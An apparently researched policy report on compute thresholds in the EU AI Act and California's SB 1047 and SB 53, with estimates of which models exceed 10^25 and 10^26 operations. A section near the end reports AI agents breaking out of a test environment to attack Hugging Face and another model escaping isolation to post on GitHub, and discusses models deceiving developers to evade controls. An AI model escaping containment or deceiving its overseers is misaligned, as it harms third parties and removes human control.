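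The Commission had suggested 10^22 operations in its April 2025 working paper, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' article *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its reference models were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

The 10^23 threshold is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations meets both conditions, but the rules don't cover it if transcription is all it does well. A chess program trained with the same compute doesn't meet the second condition. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations still counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks. The 10^25 threshold has more legal force, because duties apply as soon as a model crosses it, and the company has to rebut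 the presumption of systemic risk to be released from them.

### What counts toward the total

Under Recital 111, the compute total includes computation used to enhance a model's abilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data that a model produces). The European Commission turned this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and then specified whether particular cases count.

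| Operations spent on | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples later discarded | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | No |
| Failed experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
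| Training the larger model that a smaller one learns from (distillation) | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts toward the threshold, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. The developer can leave out the compute for a whole research run if it discards the results and keeps only the lessons.

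The counting rules do not mention reinforcement learning by name, although companies increasingly rely on it to improve their models. The updates to the model's parameters clearly count. The model also generates many attempts at each task, most of which may fail, and these probably count as well, both under the general rule and by analogy with discarded samples. Counting them can put a model over the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 0.7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 0.4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, three-quarters of it to generate attempts. With the attempts included, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the developer must notify the Commission. The total would otherwise be 0.8 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

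Distillation is the largest gap in the list. A company can train a small model on the outputs of one that used far more than 10^25 operations, and the operations used to train the larger model do not count toward the small one's total. Meyers and colleagues point out that the small model probably inherits some of the larger one's risks. If the original developer distills the model, or someone does so on its behalf, the Commission treats the result as part of the same model, so the gap mainly applies to distillation by other companies.

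*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to exclude synthetic data from the compute count. It argued that a synthetic dataset rarely ends up whole in the final training mix, and that nobody can isolate the compute used to generate the part that does. The final guidelines exempt only synthetic data that is publicly accessible. The Commission's rule makes more sense in principle, since developers can use compute to generate synthetic data that makes a model more capable. But that compute is hard to measure, and the 30% margin only partly covers the difficulty.

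### A company that fine-tunes someone else's model

Most companies that work with large models start from one that another company trained. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes responsible for the modified model as its provider. The Commission considers the company the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission calls such cases exceptional.

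For example, a hospital software company might download an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters and fine-tune it on 10 billion tokens of medical text. The developer trained the model with 2 × 10^25 operations, which puts it in the systemic-risk class. At six operations per parameter per token, the fine-tuning takes 6 × 10^21 operations, or 0.03% of the original compute. The company does not become the provider of the model, because that would take a third of the original compute, about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, or training on some 11 trillion tokens. It may still have duties as the maker of a medical product.

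If a much larger company put the same model through 5 × 10^24 operations of further training, it would not become the provider either, because that is a quarter of the original compute. But the company needs to know the original figure to work this out. If it cannot know or estimate that figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk, and the company is over the limit. It must then notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties, because the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. The industry submission noted that developers may regard their compute as highly sensitive, and that the draft code of practice had them disclose it to regulators but not to customers.

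A company that passes the one-third threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them.

The ratio also leaves a gap when training is split between companies. If one developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and a second adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The second company used less than a third of the original compute, so it is not a provider, and the first never crossed the threshold. If the first company had done all the training, it would have had to notify the Commission. An earlier draft would have added the two amounts together, but the section on modifiers in the final guidelines has no such rule. The industry submission had objected that a small company could end up with the duties of a frontier developer after a minor change, and might avoid making safety fixes for fear of crossing the threshold.

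The Commission conceded that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and called the criterion "primarily forward-looking". Heim and Koessler's figures on post-training show that a company could change a model's abilities a great deal while staying far below it. The threshold is sensible if the aim is to keep ordinary business users out of the rules, but it is a poor way to detect dangerous modifications.

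### Pressure to move the number

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new law. It has said that it could adjust the value or add further thresholds so that the rule still singles out "the most advanced models".

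The question became urgent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that it claimed matched leading ones at a fraction of their cost. That spring, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons that many models had probably used more compute than the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*).

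These two developments call for opposite changes. Raising the threshold would release the many middling models above it but miss more of the efficient ones, while lowering it would catch efficient models along with many harmless ones. Pinsent Masons thought an increase would suit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, at a time when Mario Draghi's report on competitiveness and the US vice-president, JD Vance, had both criticised European rules. It also thought the Commission could use designation to deal with a popular model such as DeepSeek's, whatever its compute. Designation seems the better way to handle efficient models, because it can pick out one without changing the rule for all the others.

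In the submission in the Bundestag register, industry asked for a threshold of 10^26 before the rules took effect in August 2025, arguing that 10^25 covered less capable models than lawmakers had intended. By Epoch AI's estimate, the higher threshold would have excluded GPT-4, one of the models the Commission had said 10^25 would capture. By 2025, though, GPT-4 was no longer among the most advanced models, which the Act is meant to track.

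The deadline passed without a change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports, citing the news service MLex, that an internal Commission note in February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities for the AI Act and put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. If the report is right, the order of work is odd, because Recital 111 pairs adjustment of the threshold with benchmarks to supplement it, and a higher threshold would make those benchmarks more necessary.

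In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (MLex) that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. Parliament and the member states then amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), dated 8 July. The main changes were later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). In early September 2026, the threshold in Article 51 was still 10^25 operations.

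### The objection that compute is not neutral

European technology law has long aimed to be technology-neutral, regulating products by what they do and how much harm they could cause, regardless of how they are built. A count of floating-point operations instead describes how a model was built. Wouter Seinen, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, called neutrality the "gold standard" for European technology laws and thought the AI Act fell short of it. He asked how the Commission would audit a company's figures and what the measure would mean for models trained on quantum computers.

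Meyers and colleagues develop the objection further. A proxy draws effort away from the question that matters, they argue, because companies and officials end up debating how to count operations when they should be asking whether a model is dangerous. Companies may also learn to game the count. And the proxy loses accuracy as developers turn to distillation, better data and specialised smaller models. (Amazon and Microsoft, both of which sell AI models, were among the organisations that supported the project, though the think tank states that they bear no responsibility for its contents.)

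One proposal is to use the number of users instead, on the grounds that it is simple, neutral between techniques, easier to measure and harder to game. This would work well for harms that grow with exposure, such as misleading answers to millions of people, but badly for the dangers that led governments to set compute thresholds. A model can help one group build a weapon even if it has few users, and nobody can count the users of a model before its release or of an open-weight model running on private machines.

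The Commission accepted much of the criticism, calling training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" in its working paper and repeating the point in the guidelines. It defends the measure because compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily, and because no other measure seemed more suitable for now. It has left open the use of benchmarks later. The industry submission preferred capability tests in principle, but it also supported compute for the time being because benchmarks went out of date too fast to give legal certainty, and because the volume of training data reveals less about a model than the quality of that data. Critics and defenders mostly agree that the measure is crude, but they differ on whether the EU can wait for a better one.

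### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the rules applied, but the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models itself, require changes, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines. It promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" and has encouraged developers to talk to the AI Office, its enforcement body, during training.

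As of early October 2026, the Commission has had these powers for two months, too short a time to judge how strictly it will apply the presumption. The powers also do not yet cover every model, because companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released in the EU before August 2025 into compliance. Those include GPT-4 and the other models that the threshold was originally meant to catch. Notifications and the arguments submitted with them are largely confidential. Smith and colleagues note that the Act provides for the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and outsiders may learn more from that. If the list had few models just above 10^25, that would suggest that companies near the threshold were winning their arguments or training smaller models to avoid it.

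## California: from a vetoed bill to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047 in February 2024, a little over three months after President Biden signed his executive order. The bill reused the order's figure of 10^26 operations and its definition of a large computing cluster, but imposed much heavier duties. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the text in its entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Before training a "covered model", a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely and write a safety plan. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned release if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm.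 From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year.

### A cost condition on top of the compute threshold

SB 1047 covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer would estimate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips could not avoid the bill by using its lower internal costs.

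The bill's findings express a wish to keep AI innovation and computing accessible to academic researchers and startups. Since a fixed compute threshold gets cheaper to cross over time, the cost condition was probably meant to exclude anyone who could not spend $100 million on one model, however cheap computing became. With both conditions in place, the bill covered a model only if

training compute > the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million ÷ price per operation)

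At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for a 10^26 run, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost condition would have been harder to meet than the compute threshold from the start. If prices halved every two years, $100 million would have bought about 2.9 × 10^26 operations after two years and 5.7 × 10^26 after four. At the same rental price, a 10^26 run on chips working at 35% of peak speed would cost about $145 million, and the compute threshold would have been the harder condition to meet until prices fell by about a third. Of two developers using the same training compute, the bill could therefore have covered only the one that used its chips less efficiently.

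The cost condition would also have limited how far the state could later widen the bill's coverage. From January 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have reset the compute figures by regulation, but the dollar amounts would have stayed in the statute and risen with inflation. If better algorithms had made models dangerous at 5 × 10^25 operations, the agency could have lowered the compute threshold to that figure. But a run of that size cost only about $35 million at Heim and Koessler's price, so the bill still would not have covered it.

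Fine-tuned models had their own threshold. A company that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to train a covered model further, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. For an original model trained with about 10^26 operations, this threshold is close to the one-third ratio that the European Commission later chose. For an original trained with 10^27, the European threshold would be 3.3 × 10^26, while California's would have remained 3 × 10^25. With a fixed figure, however, the company does not need to find out exactly how much compute the original used.

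Below the fine-tuning threshold, the original developer remained responsible for taking reasonable care that modified copies did not pose unreasonable risks. That would have been hard for developers of open-weight models, who cannot control what others do with a downloaded copy. It was probably one reason critics feared the bill would "squash the open-source AI community", as TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* put it.

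### Newsom's veto

The bill passed both houses of the legislature despite fierce industry opposition, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025), his main objection was that it targeted all large models, whatever their risk, instead of high-risk models of all sizes. In his veto message, quoted in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" that could keep pace with the technology.

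Newsom was right that a size threshold misses some dangerous models, and SB 1047 had no counterpart to the executive order's 10^23 threshold for biology. But if a rule covered high-risk models of every size and had no simple filter, every developer would have to test its models to learn whether the rule applied, including the startups and academics whom the bill's critics wanted to protect.

Wiener defended the figure only as a reason to leave small models alone, which does not require every large model to be dangerous. The ban on release did not depend on this either, since it applied only to covered models that posed an unreasonable risk. But the shutdown and audit requirements applied to every covered model, including those that turned out to be harmless. The main question is how much a developer should have to do before anyone knows whether its model is dangerous, and SB 1047 required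 much more at that stage than the notifications and tests that Heim and Koessler recommend at a compute threshold.

The objection about keeping pace was weaker, because the bill did let an agency change the compute figures without a new law.

### The working group's report of June 2025

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher who had prominently opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-written the 2023 proposal for a national registry of large models. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

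The group shared Newsom's doubts about relying on size. According to Jackson, it wanted lawmakers to also consider "evaluations of risk" and a model's "downstream footprint". According to *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the factors included a model's benchmark results, number of commercial users and level of risk, and the group wanted thresholds that the state could update as the technology changed.

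A model can't be benchmarked until it is trained, and its commercial users can't be counted until it is released, so a law that applies from the start of training needs a first filter such as compute or spending.

The working group also noted that newer systems benefit from "inference scaling", meaning they solve harder problems when they have more time to work on them. A training-compute threshold does not count the operations used this way.

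### How SB 53 shrank

Wiener introduced his next bill, SB 53, in January 2025. It initially dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. On 9 July he announced that he was expanding it into a transparency law for the largest AI companies, based on the working group's recommendations (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

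The July version applied to any "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained, or started to train, at least one foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) with more than 10^26 operations. A state Assembly committee then added a requirement of more than $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid overburdening startups. If a company met both conditions, its duties also covered its other foundation models, although it could explain in its safety plan why some of them posed no material risk of catastrophe.

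This partly addressed Newsom's objection to the earlier bill. A company with one model at 2 × 10^26 operations would also have had to account for a smaller model at 10^25, such as one distilled from the larger one. Small companies with dangerous small models would still have been exempt.

Amendments over the summer narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to a second *SB 53 (Wiener)* analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), for a hearing on 11 September. Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups opposed it, and others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, said they would oppose it unless it was amended. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Newsom signed the final version in late September 2025.

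| | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | 10^26 | 10^26, including fine-tuning |
| Money condition | Training cost above $100 million | Company revenue above $100 million | Company revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only |
| Models covered | Those above the thresholds, and modified copies of them | All foundation models of a covered company | Only those above the threshold |
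| Who could change the compute figure | Government Operations Agency | Attorney General | The legislature |

The change that mattered most for the compute threshold was the removal of models below it. Under the enacted law, a company can train a model at 2 × 10^26 operations, use it to produce a smaller and cheaper one at 5 × 10^25, and have no duty to report on the smaller one. The law only encourages developers to report serious incidents involving such models. Its findings state that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

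Under the new revenue condition, companies earning between $100 million and $500 million have lighter duties than the July version would have given them. The July version exempted companies earning less than $100 million entirely, but the enacted law gives them some duties if they train a model using more than 10^26 operations.

### Who SB 53 covers, and what they must do

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations to pre-train and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning is therefore covered, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The executive order did not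 specify whether post-training counted. SB 53 does, but its definition has none of the detail in the European Commission's guidelines and does not mention synthetic data, discarded samples or distillation.

The law imposes its duties on a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on a frontier model to cross the threshold. Because intention counts, a company can become a frontier developer before it finishes a run, as under the executive order. On the natural reading, the definition excludes a company that only fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, because it has not itself used 10^26 operations. The hospital software company in the earlier example would then have no duties under SB 53, and it would not need to know how much compute the original model took.

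This reading leaves the same gap as the European rule when two companies share the training. If one uses 7 × 10^25 operations and the other adds 5 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer. A court might close this gap, but the text does not clearly do so.

Every frontier developer must:

- publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them;
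- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.

A "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, review the plan every year and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. Joe O'Brien saw internal use as one of the gaps in the federal order of 2026.

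SB 53 does not require a shutdown capability or outside audits, and it does not ban the release of dangerous models. This helps explain how Newsom could sign a law based on the same 10^26 figure a year after objecting to size as a test. If the threshold wrongly covers a harmless model, the developer now faces mostly paperwork, so a crude filter is easier to justify.

Revenue is a better measure than training cost in one respect, because it does not depend on the price of chips or how efficiently a company uses them. But it includes all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, whether or not it comes from AI. A retailer with $1 billion in sales that trained a frontier model would have the heavier duties, while a startup that trained the same model with investors' money and had few customers yet would have only the lighter ones. This difference is hard to justify if the aim is to reduce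 catastrophic risk, although it follows the legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies.

### Who can change the number

The July version would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027 and update the definition every year. But an Attorney General who concluded that smaller or less advanced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk could only have reported this to the legislature, and covering those developers would have required a new law.

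The September amendments removed that power. The Department of Technology now reviews the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer each year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which must pass a bill to change them. The vetoed bill would have let a public body change the compute threshold itself, as the EU AI Act does. SB 53 is therefore slower to adjust than the vetoed bill, although Newsom had asked for rules that keep pace with the technology.

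The Department must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, how simple that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The first two considerations favour a compute threshold over a capability test. The third gives little support to either while regulators rely on figures that companies report themselves.

The law also directs the Department to consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. It must align its recommendations with any definition adopted in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. Some proposals for national rules, including a framework from Anthropic (2026), would use 10^25 operations. If Congress adopted that figure, the Department would have a strong legal reason to recommend a lower threshold for California.

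The California Department of Technology asked academics, companies, open-source developers and public bodies to comment on all three definitions by 1 June 2026. It said it might publish the responses with the respondents' names. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The state's list of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed as of August 2026.

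In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, listed which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The choice will also matter elsewhere, since SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Singer and his co-authors see SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. On that view, a threshold that is too high does harm even if no excluded model causes an accident, because the state learns nothing about the models below it. Co-authors Cuéllar and Michael Chen have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the subject, Cuéllar at Anthropic and Chen at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

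### The Hugging Face breach and the state's November report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Around the same time, OpenAI paused another unreleased model that had escaped an isolated environment and posted to GitHub, according to KQED. In September, Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services to recommend changes to state law. He asked them to consider outside safety evaluators and a "kill switch", both part of SB 1047, and to widen incident reporting to cover cases where a company loses control of a model (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)).

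SB 53 would probably not have required a report of the Hugging Face breach even if the agents ran on a model trained with far more than 10^26 operations. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

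The July 2025 version also covered losses of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", which would have fitted a break-in at another company much better. Amendments that summer removed this wording and dropped coverage of models below the compute threshold. Because of both changes, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not by itself make such a breach reportable.

The Government Operations Agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November 2026. An Anthropic executive has said the report found that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone left incidents such as the Hugging Face breach out of scope. The governor's published summary, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), contains no such finding, and neither does the CalMatters account, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed. The threshold could exclude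 some incidents, since an agent can break into a website without running on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the definition of an incident is enough to explain why the Hugging Face breach was out of scope.

The agency recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power for the state to order an emergency shutdown. Companies would have 48 hours to report critical incidents, instead of the current 15 days. They would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one, according to *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a commentary by Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan. Gillian Hadfield, another co-author of the 2023 registry proposal, was among the advisers on the report.

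Accounts of the plan differ on whom the standards would cover. The governor's office says "all AI companies must follow" them, whereas Wiblin describes them as binding on every large frontier company. If Wiblin is right, the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue could still determine who is covered, unless the legislature changed them. If the governor's wording is literal, neither threshold would matter for the standards. Wiblin's version seems more likely, because putting every small AI company through independent testing at each stage of development would be very expensive, and there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to examine even the largest developers in depth.

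Unlike SB 53, the plan would also regulate how companies use their computing power. Companies would report every quarter how they divide it, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. Unlike a threshold for individual models, these rules would count the inference compute that AI agents use as they work. Wiblin points out that they would depend on a definition of AI research that companies could not avoid by relabelling their projects. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, welcomed the recommendations on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown, but did not mention the cap.

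None of this is law yet. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, a few weeks before the deadline for the Department of Technology's report on the definitions. Wiblin notes that a law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028 unless two-thirds of each house voted to bring it into force at once or the governor called a special session. Without one of those steps, SB 53's threshold will probably stay at 10^26 throughout 2027.

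## Which models cross 10^25 and 10^26

A developer can check its own records to see whether a model exceeds a threshold. Outsiders have to estimate, because the leading companies keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. The best-known public list comes from Epoch AI. As of November 2026, it named 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably taken at least 10^25 operations to train. Only two of them, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. The list includes no models released after mid-2025.

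### Estimating from the outside

Epoch AI looks for candidates among recent releases from companies with enough hardware for very large training runs, models on benchmark leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It then works out each model's training compute from what the developer has disclosed. Inflection AI announced that Inflection-2 took 1.0 × 10^25 operations. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch AI calculated 3.8 × 10^25 from the number of parameters and the size of the training data. At six operations per parameter per token, that corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

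The same formula works for DeepSeek V3, the Chinese model of December 2024 on which DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model. DeepSeek's technical report gives 14.8 trillion training tokens and 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are used for each token. Six times the product of the token count and the 37 billion parameters is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. This estimate covers pre-training only.

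When a company hides the size of its model, the hardware may still be visible. For Grok 3, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) supplies enough numbers for a rough estimate. The cluster that trained the model cost an estimated $4 billion, and an H100 chip with its share of servers and networking cost between $24,000 and $48,000. At $40,000 each, the money buys 100,000 chips. The run lasted about 100 days. If the chips reached half of their peak speed in the 16-bit format:

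100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 4.3 × 10^26

Epoch AI estimates 4.6 × 10^26, based on the hardware, the training time and statements by xAI and Musk. The two results are close partly because they rely on much the same public information. With 83,000 chips at 20% utilisation, the total falls to 1.4 × 10^26, and with 167,000 chips at 60% it rises to 8.6 × 10^26. This entire sixfold range is above the American threshold of 10^26. Grok 3 would fall below the threshold only if the low estimate also included another assumption, such as half the cluster doing other work.

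The number format can add another factor of two, because an H100 runs about twice as fast in an 8-bit format. That probably explains Morrison Foerster's lower chip count for the executive order's cluster threshold.

Other estimates are based on training costs. Epoch AI calculated 1.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large from its training cost and a cloud provider's rental prices. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a much wider range, from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, because it is based on Anthropic's comment that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Anthropic also told a commentator quoted by Willison (2025) that the model would not count as a 10^26 model, and that future models would be much bigger.

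When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that the unknown model's score implies. The final estimate is the median across the available benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI hid the compute of several known models in turn and estimated it from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but its estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek-V2's estimate was 4.6 times too high.

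The method also slightly overestimated Qwen-2's training compute, so it overestimated all three Chinese models that Epoch AI names in the test. The sample is small, but the direction makes sense because the method assumes that all developers need roughly the same compute to reach a given score. A developer with unusually efficient methods will therefore seem to have used more than it did. Similarly, Epoch AI did not apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because newer models need less compute for the same score. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which gain some of their performance from inference compute.

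Epoch AI labels nine of the list's 33 estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Eight models on the list have no figure, only an argument that they must be above the threshold. Six others have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so a small error could mean they are below the threshold. One of these is Inflection-2.5, whose developer said that it used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Using Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24, but Epoch AI assumed at least 1.0 × 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, though Epoch AI cannot rule out that they exceed it.

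### Notable models and the thresholds they pass

The figures below are Epoch AI's, except those for DeepSeek V3 and for the Claude models of 2026.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Basis | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and training time, low-precision | Probably | Probably not |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Model and data size, high-precision | Yes | No |
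| Qwen-2.5 72B | September 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | Known total used to test the benchmark method | No | No |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Calculated above, pre-training only | No | No |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware and training time, high-precision | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Probably | Uncertain |
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | April 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Model and data size, high-precision | Just | No |
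| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Probably | Uncertain |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Summary page, no method given | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No figure on the list | | Probably | Unknown |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | Below 10^26, no totals | Anthropic's statement | Some, probably | No |

Epoch AI gives a central estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 and a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The 10^26 threshold falls in the middle of that range.

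The two leading Chinese open-weight models in the table are below 10^25. The Chinese models above that threshold on Epoch AI's list are Pangu Ultra, ByteDance's Doubao-pro, and Zhipu AI's GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus. The list ends in mid-2025, so it omits the Chinese open-weight models that led the field in 2026.

### Why Epoch AI's counts differ

Epoch AI counted 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The count rose to 30 in April 2025 and has since reached 33. The number above 10^26 has stayed at two since April, but they are probably not the same two models, because Anthropic released one of the current two, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. GPT-4.5 seems the most likely to have dropped out, since its current compute estimate is below 10^26.

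In September 2026, a separate Epoch AI summary page listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Adding Grok 4 brings the number of models above 10^26 to three, one of them speculative. This is the best public count, but it is more than a year out of date.

Epoch AI also counts models differently in different places. Its forecasts count training runs, so DeepSeek V3 and R1 count as one model. Its 33-model list mostly follows the same rule and leaves out fine-tuned versions of Llama, but it includes GPT-4o as well as o1 and o3, which OpenAI may have built on GPT-4o. The forecasts also cover only "notable" models, such as highly cited ones or those with record scores. This restriction matters most for low thresholds. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23, but only 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate.

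Epoch AI also redefined its confidence grades as 90% intervals, according to its *Changelog*. GPT-4's estimate is "speculative" on the methods page and "low-precision" on the list, so a difference in grade between two pages does not necessarily mean that new evidence appeared.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train the company's Claude models. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some took far fewer. He credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported his remarks in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist,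 made the same claim in a post that day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

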